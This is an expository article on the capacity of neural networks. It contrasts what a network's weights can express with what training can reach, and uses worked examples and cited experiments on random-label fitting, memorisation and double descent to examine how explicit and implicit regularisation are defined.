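# Representational capacity and effective capacity: explicit and implicit regularisation in neural networks

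## Models as sets of functions, and the gap between training and test error

The capacity of a neural network can mean either the set of functions that its weights can express, called representational capacity, or the set that training can reach, called effective capacity. Both matter for overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones, and for regularisation, which covers techniques against overfitting. Under one proposal, a technique is explicit regularisation if it removes functions from the set that the weights can express, and implicit regularisation if it leaves that set alone and changes only what training can reach.

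### From weights to functions

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Once every weight has a value, the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Training is the search for good weights.

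A network with a single unit and three weights computes f(x) = a · max(0, wx + b). With a = 1, w = 1 and b = 0, the graph is flat to the left of zero and climbs with slope one to the right. Other values move the corner, change the slope or flip the ramp over, but no values produce a parabola. The model is the set of all functions that a, w and b can produce. Learning theory calls this set a hypothesis class, written H, and a learning procedure chooses a function from it. Counting weights is not the same as counting functions, because two different settings can give the same function. For example, a = 2, w = 1 and a = 1, w = 2, both with b = 0, give the same ramp.

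### Training error, test error and the gap

A loss function scores one prediction against the right answer. For classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Training usually lowers a smoother loss, because a tiny change in the weights rarely changes the number of mistakes, so that number gives no guidance on how to adjust them.

The training error of a function f is its average loss on the n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) in the training set:

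R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The test error R(f) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source as the training data. The source is unknown, so practitioners can only estimate R(f), using a test set that played no part in training. The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f), where R̂(f) is the training error. As Hardt and Recht (2021) remark in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, test error is therefore training error plus the gap, so once training has pushed the training error to zero, the test error equals the gap. The gap only covers new data from the same source, and Hardt and Recht warn that a model with a small gap can still fail badly when conditions shift slightly from those of the training set.

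Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly. A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than training examples, which makes interpolation easy in practice. Many image classifiers are overparameterised, but Wilson notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that large language models often are not.

"Overfitting" ordinarily means that a model fits the data more closely than they warrant and is assumed to predict poorly as a result. *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) uses the word only for the close fit, because deep networks often fit this closely without predicting poorly.

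### Why a good score means less when there was more to choose from

Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions and a candidate guesses at random. The chance of a perfect score is 1 in 1,024, so a perfect score is good evidence that the candidate knows something. If a thousand people guess at random, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is about 62 per cent, so a perfect score from the best of them is only weak evidence of knowledge. Training similarly searches a class of functions for one with a low training error, and the larger the class, the more likely it is that some useless function in it scores well by luck.

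Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the n training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. For a single function fixed before anyone has seen the data, the training error is an average of n independent losses, each with expected value equal to the test error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²).

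This is no help for the function that training returns, because training chose it after seeing the data. Hernández-García (2020), in *Data augmentation and image understanding*, makes the point that somewhere in the class there may be a function whose training error is wildly misleading for this particular sample, and nothing in the single-function result prevents training from choosing it. The guarantee has to cover all the candidates together. If there are M of them, the chance that at least one is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, M · exp(−2nε²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound for a finite class, here in the form that Lampert (2018), in *Statistical Machine Learning*, uses. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the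 class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + sqrt((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The extra term shrinks with the square root of n, the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. M is the size of the class, and it enters only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of functions only doubles ln M. δ is the probability that an unrepresentative sample breaks the guarantee. Choosing a small δ adds little to the bound, since ln(1/δ) is only about 3 at δ = 0.05. In the guessing example, with M = 1,000, n = 10 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.70, so a perfect score guarantees only that the test error is at most about 0.70. Hernández-García's version has 2M in place of M because it also bounds how far the training error can overstate the test error.

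A guarantee of this kind, which holds for every function in the class at once, is an instance of uniform convergence. The guarantee is the same however the training procedure picks its function. It is pessimistic because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities as though no two functions ever failed on the same sample, whereas two nearly identical functions will usually fail together. Lampert calls the result "usually overly pessimistic".

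### Measuring classes that are too large to count

If weights can be any real number, M is infinite and the bound is empty. (A computer stores weights with finite precision, which makes M finite but enormous.) Learning theory has other ways to measure a class, and the oldest in common use is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension. It applies to functions that give one of two labels. Let Π(n) be the largest number of different labellings that functions in H can produce on any n points:

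Π(n) = max over x₁, …, xₙ of |{(h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)) : h in H}|

VC(H) = the largest n for which Π(n) = 2ⁿ

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that label a number positive if it lies above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never make the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Linear classifiers with d inputs and an offset have VC dimension d + 1, which equals their number of weights, but the two numbers can differ for other classes. Lampert's examples include the rule sign(sin(ωx)), which has a single weight ω and an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

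The bound for finite sets of functions also holds with the VC dimension in place of ln M, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Lampert's version is uninformative unless n exceeds the VC dimension.

Rademacher complexity replaces the worst-case set of points with the actual inputs. Toss a fair coin for each training input to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, and ask how closely the best function in the class can match them:

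Rad(H) = E_σ [ sup over f in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

E_σ is the average over the coin tosses, and "sup" is in effect the largest value any function in the class attains. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit noise on these inputs. A class with one function scores 0, since its agreements and disagreements with random signs cancel on average. A class of ±1-valued functions that can match every pattern of signs scores 1, the maximum. The extra term in the corresponding bound is twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus a small term that depends on δ.

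This measure can reflect the size of the weights as well as their number. The norm of a weight vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lampert shows that for linear functions whose weights have norm at most B, on inputs of length at most r, the Rademacher complexity is at most Br/√n, a bound that does not depend on the number of weights. A class of linear models with a million small weights can therefore be smaller by this measure than a class with a hundred large ones.

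### Six techniques, and what each does during training

Almost all neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction at each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set.

The other five techniques alter this loop. Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights and λ is a number that the user sets, so each step also pulls the weights a little towards zero. Dropout sets a new random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step; after training, the network uses all of them. Early stopping ends the loop before the training loss has reached its minimum. Usually the user checks the error on a separate validation set at intervals, stops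 when that error begins to rise, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest validation error.

For each unit in the network, batch normalisation subtracts the average value over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Data augmentation changes the training examples: each time an image comes up, the training program randomly crops it or varies its brightness or colour, and keeps the same label.

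### Good predictions from a model that could memorise

The classical view is that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. It first falls, because small models are too simple, and then rises, because large models begin to fit random variation in the training sample. Wilson quotes a standard statistics textbook's warning that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly.

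In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) reported results that fit this picture badly. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, all small photographs, in ten classes. One of their networks, a reduced version of the Inception architecture, had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. It classified all the training images correctly. Its test accuracy was 85.75 per cent with neither weight decay nor data augmentation, and 89.31 per cent with random cropping alone.

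Large size did not guarantee good generalisation. When the researchers turned off the same regularisers, a plain network with one hidden layer and 1,209,866 weights also fitted every training image, but it got only 50.51 per cent of the test images right. The two networks have the same training error and roughly similar numbers of weights, yet their generalisation gaps are about 14 and 49 percentage points.

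More recent measurements show the same pattern. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) trained six residual networks (networks whose layers add their output to their input) on CIFAR-10, increasing the depth so that the number of weights rose from 269,000 to 1.72 million. The training error was at most 0.16 per cent throughout, and the gap between training and test error narrowed from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points, with one small reversal. Their figure for the VC dimension rose about fortyfold over the same range. When they widened a fully connected network from 6 million to 115 million weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gap neither clearly narrowed nor clearly widened, staying near 2 percentage points.

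Wilson argues that none of this is mysterious or special to neural networks. A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, can fit pure noise perfectly. It still gives a reasonable curve when the data have structure, because the penalty makes it use the low-order terms first. The polynomial does reproduce the phenomenon, but its preference for simple functions is written into its loss, whereas the Inception network that reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy was trained without weight decay or data augmentation. The same architecture could also fit the training photographs with random labels, so its class was large enough to memorise them. With the true labels, SGD still returned a function that generalised to new photographs.

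## Two meanings of capacity

Researchers broadly agree on how to define representational capacity, the range of functions a network can express with some setting of its weights. Effective capacity, the range of functions that training can reach, is harder to define, and the usual idea of implicit regularisation depends on it.

### What the weights can express and what training can reach

In *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of their deep learning textbook, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) informally define a model's capacity as its ability to fit a wide variety of functions. They then distinguish representational capacity from effective capacity. Representational capacity is the family of functions that a learning algorithm can choose from by varying the weights, or the model's hypothesis class. In practice, the algorithm rarely finds the best function in this family and instead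 finds one that greatly reduces the training error. Because of limitations like this, the algorithm's effective capacity may be less than the model's representational capacity.

Goodfellow and colleagues give no formula for effective capacity. They mostly treat it as falling short of representational capacity because an imperfect optimiser leaves part of the model's power unused. They say effective capacity is hard to determine for deep networks because it depends on the optimiser, and theorists understood little about the kind of optimisation problem involved in deep learning.

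One of their examples shows why the difference matters. They generate training points from a quadratic curve and fit a polynomial of degree nine, which has more coefficients than there are points. Infinitely many such polynomials, including the true quadratic, pass through every training point. Their fitting method, the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, picks a different one, whose graph has a deep valley between two training points where the true curve has none.

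Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, turned effective capacity into a set with an exact definition. They write A for a learning algorithm, by which they mean the model together with the full training procedure. One of their examples is to train LeNet, an early image classifier, for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) using SGD with a step size of 0.01. A(D) is the set of functions that this algorithm can return on a data set D. It is a set and not a single function because training involves chance, for instance in the initial weights and the choice of batches. Then

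EC(A) = {h : there is a data set D such that h is in A(D)}

A function therefore belongs to the effective capacity if training could return it on some data set, however odd. Training only sets weights, so EC(A) cannot extend beyond the representational capacity. Changing the number of epochs or the step size gives a different algorithm and possibly a different EC(A), but the network can still express the same functions. Arpit and colleagues list both longer training and extra units as ways to raise effective capacity.

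Arpit and colleagues concluded that even the effective capacity of deep networks may be too large for traditional learning theory to explain why they generalise. Gradient-based training and early stopping could in principle leave most of the memorising functions out of reach, but the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments fitted random labels without needing much more training time.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation as a claim about sets

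The proposal under test comes from Hernández-García, who takes over both terms from Goodfellow and colleagues. Let H₀ be the set of functions that a model can express, for instance a given network architecture. A technique is explicit regularisation if applying it replaces H₀ with a smaller set H₁ inside it:

H₁ ⊊ H₀

The symbol means "proper subset", so every function in H₁ is also in H₀, and at least one function in H₀ is not in H₁. Implicit regularisation is any reduction of overfitting that comes from something other than an explicit technique. It does not change H₀ but may reduce the effective capacity. Hernández-García writes that some functions "may never be found, but theoretically they could be".

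He classes weight decay and other penalties on the size of the weights, dropout, and stochastic depth (which drops whole layers at random during training) as explicit regularisation. He classes the effects of SGD, batch normalisation, early stopping and data augmentation as implicit. He also treats the optimiser's limitations more favourably than the textbook account does, since if they count as regularisation, failing to reach some functions can be a benefit.

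Hernández-García points out that the definition treats explicit regularisation as a type of technique but implicit regularisation as an effect. This has consequences that he does not discuss. A technique that removes functions from H₀ counts as explicit regularisation even if it makes predictions worse. A step size so small that the network learns nothing reduces the set of functions that training can reach, but it is not implicit regularisation, because it does not improve generalisation. If weight decay helps partly by changing the path that gradient descent takes, that benefit does not count as implicit regularisation either, because weight decay is classed as an explicit technique.

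The definition also depends on the starting point, H₀. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across an image. A fully connected layer of the same size can compute anything the convolutional layer can, by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the others, but a convolutional layer can't compute everything a fully connected layer can. Switching to convolution therefore removes functions, and is explicit regularisation, if H₀ is the fully connected network, but removes nothing if H₀ is already the convolutional network. Hernández-García mentions convolutional layers as regularising unintentionally, which fits his definition only if the convolutional network is the starting point.

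### The 2018 wording and the rival criteria

Two years earlier, *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (Hernández-García and König, 2018) had defined the distinction between explicit and implicit regularisation differently. It defined explicit regularisation techniques as those designed "specifically and solely" to constrain a model's effective capacity in order to reduce overfitting. Such techniques are not an essential part of the architecture, the data or the learning algorithm, and a user can typically add or remove them easily. It defined implicit regularisation as the reduction of overfitting by features of the architecture, data or algorithm that do not have that specific purpose.

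The 2020 thesis defines explicit regularisation by representational capacity instead of effective capacity, and drops the designer's purpose and ease of removal as criteria. These changes affect how at least one technique, early stopping, is classified. Early stopping is meant to prevent overfitting, limits what training can reach, and is easy to switch off, so it fits the 2018 description of explicit regularisation well. The introduction of the 2018 preprint lists it with weight decay and dropout among techniques that researchers proposed as regularisers. The thesis omits it from the corresponding list and gives it as an example of implicit regularisation.

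The change also makes it easier to defend both texts' claim about data augmentation. Hernández-García and König argued that augmentation is not explicit regularisation because it does not reduce effective capacity. That is doubtful under the definition of Arpit and colleagues. Training with augmentation amounts to training without it on a larger data set made of transformed copies. With the same number of steps, any function that training reaches with augmentation could therefore also be reached without it on some data set. Augmentation cannot increase effective capacity in this sense, and it may well reduce it.

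Experiments suggest that augmentation does limit what a network can memorise. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, 2022) trained networks on random labels with augmentation. The networks eventually fit the original training images, but in one run the training loss did not start to fall for about 3,000 epochs. The researchers' explanation is that the network lacks the capacity to memorise every transformed copy separately, so it must rely on what the copies of each image have in common. The 2020 definition avoids the problem because augmentation does not change H₀, whatever its effect on training.

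Other researchers used "explicit regularisation" and "implicit regularisation" without defining them, so Hernández-García inferred their criteria from their usage. Neyshabur's 2017 thesis on implicit regularisation in deep learning excludes, as explicit regularisation, penalty terms, dropout, weight decay and training with a single pass through the data. This is close to a list of what practitioners already call regularisation. In work by Poggio and colleagues from the same year, regularisation seems to be implicit when training ends with small weights although no term in the objective favours them, so explicit regularisation would mean a penalty in the objective. Zhang and colleagues counted data augmentation as explicit, apparently because someone has to decide to use it.

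Three broad criteria are in use: the purpose of a technique, whether it adds a visible term to the loss, and how it affects the set of functions that the model can express. These criteria classify the six techniques differently.

| Technique | By purpose | By a visible term in the loss | By capacity, as Hernández-García applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | explicit | explicit | explicit |
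| Dropout | explicit | unclear | explicit |
| Early stopping | explicit | implicit | implicit |
| Data augmentation | disputed | implicit | implicit |
| Batch normalisation | implicit | implicit | implicit |
| SGD | implicit | implicit | implicit |

Dropout is hard to classify under the loss criterion because it adds no penalty to the loss formula but changes the loss that each training step lowers. Data augmentation is disputed under the purpose criterion. Zhang and colleagues called it explicit regularisation, but Hernández-García and König argued that its purpose is to supply more examples, not to constrain the model.

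These disagreements affect what experiments seem to show. Zhang and colleagues switched off data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and concluded that explicit regularisation is not necessary for a network to generalise. Someone who classes augmentation as implicit would need to test a different claim, by switching off only weight decay and dropout.

### Two weights and one training example

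A model small enough to work through by hand shows how far apart the two capacities can be. It takes an input made of two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and predicts

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Each pair of weights gives a different function, so H₀ is a plane with one point for each pair (w₁, w₂). The training set is a single example, the input (1, 2) with the label 5. A pair of weights fits it with zero training error if w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. These pairs form a line in the plane, which includes the weights (1, 2) and (5, 0). At the new input (1, 0), however, the weights (1, 2) give a prediction of 1 and the weights (5, 0) give 5.

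Suppose the loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is the error multiplied by the input:

gradient = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2)

Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so every step moves the weights forwards or backwards along the direction (1, 2). With weights starting at (0, 0) and a step size of 0.1, the initial prediction is 0, which is 5 too low, so the first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). The prediction is now 2.5, and the next step adds (0.25, 0.5). Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 2).

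If training instead starts from (3, 0), the prediction is 3, only 2 too low, and the weights move along the same direction until they reach (3, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 2) = (3.4, 0.8). These weights also fit, since 3.4 + 1.6 = 5. To finish at (5, 0), training would have to start at a point such as (4, −2).

| Starting weights | Final weights | Norm of final weights | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
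| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.49 | 3.4 |
| (4, −2) | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |

All three runs use the same model, example and loss, and H₀ is the whole plane in each, so the different predictions come only from the starting point. The run from zero ends at the smallest-norm weights that fit the example, which is an instance of a general result about linear models.

Whether this preference for small weights is regularisation depends on the rule that generated the data. If the true rule is x₁ + 2x₂, the run from zero learns it exactly. If the true rule is 5x₁, the same run is wrong by 4 at the input (1, 0), while the run from (4, −2) would have learned the rule exactly. Hernández-García defines implicit regularisation as a reduction of overfitting, so the same procedure applied to the same training example provides it only under the first rule.

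### Which data sets count

The example also reveals a difficulty with defining effective capacity by what training can reach on "some" data set. Take gradient descent from zero on the two-weight model, and choose any weights w = (w₁, w₂) as the target. Train on one example whose input is w itself and whose label is the squared norm of w, which is w₁² + w₂². The weights move from zero along the direction of w, and when they arrive at w the prediction is w₁ × w₁ + w₂ × w₂, which equals the label. With a small enough step size, training stops there. To reach (5, 0), for instance, the training example is the input (5, 0) with the label 25. (If the step size is fixed and w is too long for training to settle, multiplying both the input and the label by the same small number solves the problem.)

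Every function in H₀ is therefore in EC(A), and the two capacities are equal. Under this definition the procedure does not shrink capacity, although on the example with input (1, 2) and label 5 it could return only one of the infinitely many functions that fit.

Stopping training early does not change this. With step size η, a single step from zero moves the weights to η × label × input, so any weights w can be reached from one example with input w and label 1/η. A procedure that stops after one step can do much less with any given data set than full training, but its effective capacity is still the whole plane. Hernández-García's remark that early stopping reduces effective capacity is therefore false for this model under Arpit and colleagues' definition.

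The restriction becomes visible if the inputs stay fixed and only the labels vary. With the input (1, 2) and a label y, gradient descent from zero ends at

w = (y/5) · (1, 2)

As y varies over all real numbers, these weights trace a line through the origin. This line is the reachable set, and it is only a small part of the plane that makes up H₀. Starting from (3, 0) gives a parallel line. Every function on the line through the origin predicts 0 at the input (2, −1), whatever the training label was, because gradient descent never moves the weights in that direction. H₀ as a whole contains functions that predict any value there.

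The reachable set still fits the training example as well as H₀ does, since for each label y it contains a function that outputs exactly y at (1, 2). Testing how well the model can fit arbitrary labels on its training inputs would therefore not distinguish the two sets. They differ only in their functions' predictions at other inputs, which determine test error.

Each training input gives a line through the origin, and together these lines cover the plane. Taking the union over all possible data sets therefore removes the restriction that each data set imposes. The reachable set keeps this restriction, but it depends on the specific training inputs as well as the model and procedure, so it can't be defined for an architecture and an optimiser alone. An intermediate definition could allow only data sets of a certain kind, such as labelled photographs, but someone would then have to specify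 which kind.

Arpit and colleagues had a similar doubt about their own notion, based on experiments. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for one epoch, 100 times, with different initial weights and a different data order each time. With the real images, the network got many of the examples consistently right or consistently wrong across runs. When random noise replaced the images, the examples differed in how often the network got them right by about as much as chance would produce. The effective capacity was the same in both cases because the network and training procedure were the same, but how training used that capacity depended on the data. They concluded that notions of effective capacity that do not depend on the data set are unlikely to explain how well deep networks generalise.

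The argument from one training example works because a linear model has simple training dynamics. A deep network trained on examples labelled by a target function may fail to recover that function. Arpit and colleagues note that it is unclear which of the functions a deep network can express are reachable by gradient-based training. The network's effective capacity in their sense may therefore be a proper subset of H₀, but the argument does not show how much smaller it is.

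### Restriction bias and preference bias

The distinction between what a model can express and what a learner tends to choose is older than deep learning. In 1980, Tom Mitchell used the word "bias" for any reason to choose one generalisation over another, apart from strict agreement with the examples. Dietterich described two general forms of bias in the 1990 review article *Machine Learning*. Under a "restricted hypothesis space bias", the learner assumes that the right rule is in a limited subset of the possible rules. Under a "preference bias", the learner ranks the rules and looks for the highest-ranked one that agrees with the examples. Mitchell's 1997 textbook uses the names restriction bias and preference bias.

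Suppose a learner has to classify objects using three yes-or-no features. There are eight kinds of object, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling them. Only 27 of these rules are conjunctions, in which each feature must be present, must be absent or does not matter. A learner that considers only conjunctions has a restriction bias. A learner that can use any of the 256 rules but tries the shortest first has a preference bias, and it can learn any of them given enough examples.

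Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) contrast two classic algorithms in these terms. ID3, which builds decision trees, searches only part of a complete set of rules, working from simple trees to complex ones, while Candidate-Elimination searches all of an incomplete set. Montana State University's course notes *Decision Tree Learning* recommend a preference bias over a restriction bias in general, partly because a restriction can exclude the true rule, and then the learner can't find it however much data it has. The notes add that some learners have both biases.

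Riddle's notes describe a learner that has both kinds of bias and closely resembles the two-weight model. In this learner, the LMS (least mean squares) algorithm, a form of gradient descent on the squared error, adjusts the weights of a linear function. Allowing only linear functions is a restriction bias, and the weight adjustment supplies the preference bias.

In *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, Gordon and desJardins (1995) draw a distinction that more closely matches the two capacities. A representational bias fixes the set of hypotheses a learner can consider, and a procedural bias fixes the order in which it considers them. They divide the procedural bias into the moves available from each hypothesis and a ranking of the hypotheses, and note that the two need not agree, since a search can move from a better-ranked hypothesis to a worse-ranked one. The online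 textbook ArtInt likewise separates the preference for small decision trees from a "search bias", which arises because the tree an algorithm returns depends on its search strategy.

This division suits gradient descent well. In the two-weight model, all weights that fit the data have the same loss, so the starting point and the one direction in which the steps can move determine the final weights. The result looks like a preference for weights close to the start, although nobody specified that preference.

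The distinction between explicit and implicit regularisation differs from that between restriction bias and preference bias in two ways. First, restriction bias includes the choice of the model, H₀, whereas explicit regularisation applies only after that choice. Second, the two distinctions classify weight decay differently. Its penalty grows with the size of the weights, which ranks the functions in H₀ without excluding any. On the older definitions that is a preference bias, of the type that Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, but Hernández-García treats weight decay as a standard example of a technique that removes functions from the model.

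## How effective capacity is measured

Nobody can list all the functions that a training procedure might return, so researchers measure effective capacity indirectly. They usually train a network on data with no pattern to learn, such as photographs with random labels, and measure how much of the data it can fit, since it can fit such data only by memorising them.

### The random-label test

Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one of the ten classes, drawn at random. Each image kept the same random label throughout training. They trained their networks by SGD with the same settings as for the true labels, and without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation.

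The small Inception network, which has 1.6 million weights, fitted 100 per cent of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The network, the optimiser and the settings were the same in both runs, so they cannot by themselves explain why the generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with the true labels and about 90 with the random ones.

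When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Convolutional networks also fitted images of pure noise.

ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, the full-size version of the network, fitted most but not all of the random labels.

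| Network | Data | Regularisers on | Random labels fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | none | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | none | 99.82% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | CIFAR-10 | none | 99.34% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | none | 95.20% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | dropout and weight decay | 91.18% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | weight decay | 87.81% |

Oddly, the network fitted more random labels with dropout and weight decay together than with weight decay alone. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the settings for random labels, and they thought that tuning might well bring the fit to 100 per cent. Weight decay did not stop Inception or the fully connected networks from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, but AlexNet, an older convolutional network, failed to converge on them with weight decay.

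### Why fitting noise gives a lower bound

Any function that training returns is in the effective capacity. Fitting a single labelling of the CIFAR-10 images is also evidence that training can fit many others, because the labels were drawn at random from 10^50,000 possibilities. If training could fit only one labelling in a thousand, it would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting the one drawn. It can therefore almost certainly fit a large share of them, and each labelling needs a different function.

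The result is a lower bound because the network might have fitted more images if CIFAR-10 had contained more. A failure does not give an upper bound, because it can have more than one explanation. AlexNet's failure with weight decay could mean that weight decay left no suitable function in the model, or that the step size was wrong for that loss.

The test also gives an estimate of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random signs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this complexity must be close to its maximum of 1 for two-label versions of their tasks, which makes the corresponding bound on test error useless. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to estimate it with less computation. An extra output layer learns random labels while the main network learns the correct ones.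 Across image classifiers of different widths, the extra layer's accuracy correlated strongly with the accuracy the whole network reached when trained on random labels.

As in the model with two weights, fitting the training labels does not determine a network's outputs on other inputs. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, each from different initial weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but their predictions on test images were confident and differed from one network to the next. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on the test images too. Training can therefore reach many functions for a single random labelling, depending on the initial weights.

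### How many weights memorising requires

The random-label test concerns what training can reach. A separate line of theory asks how many weights a network needs before some setting of them fits any labels at all, which is a question about representational capacity. Zhang and colleagues proved that 2n + d weights are enough for n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their network has one hidden layer of n ReLU units and computes

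c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

Here a is a list of d weights that all the units share, bⱼ is the threshold of unit j, and wⱼ is its output weight. In the proof, a is chosen so that a·x differs for every training input. This orders the inputs along a line, and one threshold is placed just below each value of a·x. Only the first unit is active at the first input, only the first two at the second, and so on, so the output weights can be solved for one at a time.

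Suppose three inputs sit at positions 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and labels 1, 0 and 1. The first label requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third requires 2.5 × 2 + 1.5 × (−6) + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. The same steps work for any labels.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to d = 2,352 numbers each, so a two-layer ReLU network with 102,352 weights could fit any labels on all n = 50,000 of them. The small Inception network has about sixteen times as many weights. The figure of 102,352 is low only because the hidden units share one input weight vector, a. In an ordinary fully connected network each unit has its own, and the total would be (d + 2)n, or about 118 million.

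Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, found a construction with two hidden layers that fits the same data with fewer weights, about 1.25 million. They define a network's memorisation capacity as the largest N for which it can fit any labels on any N distinct inputs. The VC dimension requires this for only one set of N inputs, so it is at least as large as the memorisation capacity. Yun and colleagues showed that a network with W weights can memorise on the order of W examples, and known upper bounds on the VC dimension mean that a network of fixed depth cannot memorise much more than that.

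None of this guarantees that training finds weights that memorise the data. Yun and colleagues proved that if SGD starts close enough to such weights, it quickly finds a nearby point with a much smaller loss. But ordinary training starts from random weights, which may be far from any that memorise the data.

### Real data and noise

A network that can memorise its training set does not necessarily do so when the labels make sense. Arpit and colleagues compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random data. They measured how strongly each training example affected the loss later in training. Only some examples had a large effect on real data, whereas nearly all did on random data. They also counted the images whose predicted class would change after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Networks trained on random data had more of these images, which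 suggests that they had learned a more complicated function.

When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set. It then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards.

They also tested whether regularisers affect memorising random labels differently from learning real data. They trained a separate convolutional network for each combination of data, technique and strength, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and weight decay from 0 to 1, and compared training accuracy on random labels with validation accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 data. Dropout was the most effective at reducing accuracy on random labels without harming validation accuracy on real data, particularly in combination with adversarial training, which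 trains the network on images slightly altered to make it misclassify them.

Zhang and colleagues' network still fitted 91 per cent of random ImageNet labels with dropout. The two results are compatible, because dropout's effect depends on its strength and because Arpit and colleagues found that regularisers mainly slow memorisation. A network's score on random labels therefore depends on how long it trains. A lower score need not mean worse results on real data.

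### Effective model complexity and double descent

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, reduced effective capacity to a single number. The effective model complexity, or EMC, of a training procedure T is the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no training error:

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples from D ≤ ε }

D is the source of the data, and the average is over training sets of size n. Nakkiran and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and said they had no principled way of choosing it. As in Arpit and colleagues' definition, T covers both the model and how it is trained.

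Because the EMC depends on D, it also depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. In the model with two weights, gradient descent can fit arbitrary labels on two examples in general, but not on three. If the labels follow a rule of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, it can fit any number of examples, and its EMC is infinite. A high EMC on real labels can therefore mean that the model can memorise many examples or that it has learned the rule.

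Nakkiran and colleagues used the EMC to explain double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model grows. Belkin and colleagues named it in 2018. In one experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained residual networks of increasing width for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the labels wrong. Test error peaked at about the width where the networks could only just fit the training set, where the EMC is close to n.

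Their explanation is that a network at this point has effectively only one way to fit the data, and fitting the wrong labels distorts the whole function. A larger network can fit the same data, including the wrong labels, in many ways, and SGD can find one that still predicts well.

In the same account, training time and dataset size also change the EMC relative to n. Longer training raises the EMC, and for large networks test error could fall, rise and fall again over a single run. More data raises n, so it can move a model towards the peak in test error. For translation models of some sizes, training on 18,000 sentences gave worse results than training on 4,000.

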